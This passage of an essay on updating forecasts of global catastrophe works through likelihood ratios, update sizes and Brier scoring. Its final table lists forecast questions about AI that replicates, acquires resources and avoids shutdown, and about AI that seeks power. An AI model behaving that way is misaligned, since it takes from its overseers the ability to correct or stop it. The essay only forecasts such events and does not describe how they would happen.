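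The ratio must compare worlds where the catastrophe happens with worlds where it doesn't, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose the 4% came from a 20% chance that such a pandemic is feasible and a 20% chance that it happens if feasible. If the finding is twice as likely when the pandemic is feasible as when it isn't, the chance of feasibility rises from 20% to 33%, and the entry rises only to 6.7%. More findings of this kind can't raise the entry above 20% unless the person also raises their estimate of the chance that someone would carry out the attack.

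Evidence of faster AI progress, by contrast, raises every entry. The record's owner gives misaligned AI a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe if progress is fast and 1% if it is slow. For pandemics, the figures are 7% and 3%. If news triples the odds of fast progress, its probability rises from 25% to 50%, and each entry becomes the simple average of its two figures. The next table shows each piece of news separately.

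| | Before | After the biologists' finding | After news of faster progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Pandemics that people start | 4% | 7.7% | 5% |
| Robot forces that people command | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Infrastructure failures | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Residual | 1% | 1% | 1.5% |
| **Total** | 8.3% | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| **After pooling with the panel** | 5.1% | 6.9% | 7.4% |

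The biologists' finding doubles the odds for pandemics but multiplies the odds for the total by only about 1.5, because the other entries don't change. Doubling the odds for the total would give 15.3%, which considerably overstates the finding's effect.

The two new totals are nearly the same, but if a new law then halved the risk from pandemics, the first would fall to 8.1% and the second only to 9.4%.

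The pooled figures differ more because news about speed also moves the panel's figure, from 2% to 3%. The panel answered before the biologists' finding, so the 2% in the middle column is out of date. If the experts had reacted to the finding about as strongly as the record's owner did, their figure would be about 2.9%, and the pooled figure would also be 7.4%.

The recorded estimate should also change after a year with no catastrophe and no relevant news. If 2027 is such a year and the yearly risk is constant, the pandemic entry falls from 4% to about 3.8%, because 23 years remain instead of 24.

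### How large the steps should be

Good forecasters usually update their estimates often and by small amounts. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern among the most accurate forecasters in a four-year tournament, using more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The least skilled tended to enter the same number again or to make rare, large revisions.

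Forecasters who took small steps did better because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction. Their success therefore doesn't show that shrinking every revision would make a forecaster more accurate. Still, an experiment suggests that people can learn the habit. In Scientific American, the researchers report giving about half the participants, chosen at random, an hour of training in forecasting. The trained group updated more often and in smaller steps, and its forecasts were more accurate.

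The finding is hard to apply to small probabilities because Atanasov and colleagues measured steps in percentage points. By that measure, going from 0.1% to 1% is a tiny step, even though it requires strong evidence, and Smith's nine-point rise looks modest.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, offer a test that takes the starting point into account. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability. If someone updates by Bayes' rule until the answer is known, their expected movement over the whole life of the forecast is

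p × (1 − p)

where p is the first probability. For example, somebody watching two tosses of a fair coin starts with a 25% chance of two heads, so the expected movement is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability goes to 50% and then to either 0% or 100%, and the movement is 5/16. The average is 3/16, as the formula requires.

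For a forecast that starts at 1%, the expected lifetime movement is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. Smith's single revision to 10% was a movement of 0.09², or 0.0081, which is about 82% of that expected total.

But 0.0099 is an average, and movement varies widely between forecasts. Most forecasts that start at 1% fall to zero with little movement, while about one in a hundred rises to 100% and moves a great deal. A forecaster who updates perfectly can have up to a 10% chance of going from 1% to 10% at some point, so one such jump is unusual but doesn't prove an error. The simplest version of the test rejects Bayesian updating with 95% confidence only when movement reaches 20 times its expected value. From a start of 1%, that is 0.198, which would require Smith to go from 1% to 10% and back more than twelve times. The test also assumes that the person was aware of all the possibilities from the start,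 but part of Smith's rise came from scenarios he had neglected.

The test is better at catching people who revise too much than people who revise too little, because no single series of tiny changes is enough to show that someone is ignoring evidence. A swing between 33% and 66%, like the ones Paul Christiano described, has a movement of about 0.11. The expected lifetime total for somebody who starts at 50% is 0.25, so three such swings exceed it. Even practised forecasters move too much. Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more movement than expected in forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events. A person should therefore record a new figure only when they can name the observation behind it, and treat other changes as noise.

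### Scoring forecasts before 2050

A forecaster can't wait for doom to check a forecast of it, but can score forecasts of the observations in the record, which have earlier deadlines. For a yes-or-no question, the tournament's Brier score is 2 × (1 − f)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and answering 50% always scores 0.5.

On the mathematics question, the median sceptic said 20%, which scores 1.28, and the median worried expert said 10%, which scores 1.62. The experts did better than the superforecasters on the 2022 tournament's question about a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad, scoring 1.67 with 8.6% against 1.91 with 2.3%. All four forecasts would have scored better at 50%. Two questions about mathematics can't show which side forecasts AI better, but they suggest that both sides underestimated how fast it would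 improve.

Harm events bear more directly on doom, provided the groups disagree about how likely they are. The LEAP panel's experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to its question about smaller AI disasters. Worried experts and sceptics disagreed much more on some of the questions from 2023. The last two columns of the next table show the worried experts' median probability of each answer divided by the sceptics'.

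| By 2030 | Worried experts | Sceptics | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25 | 0.76 |
| Developers try to disable an AI that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 6 | 0.74 |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage within three days | 17% | 3% | 5.7 | 0.86 |

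Any of these events will be substantial evidence that the worried experts understand AI better, while the absence of all three will be much weaker evidence for the sceptics. The three ratios in the last column multiply to 0.48, but the events probably tend to occur together, so the correct ratio lies between 0.48 and 0.74.

If a group does well on these questions, its views on how capable and hard to control AI will become deserve more weight. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open whether its estimate of the chance of doom by 2100 also deserves more weight. The sceptics' estimates are low partly because they think killing everyone would be difficult, and none of these events would test that belief.
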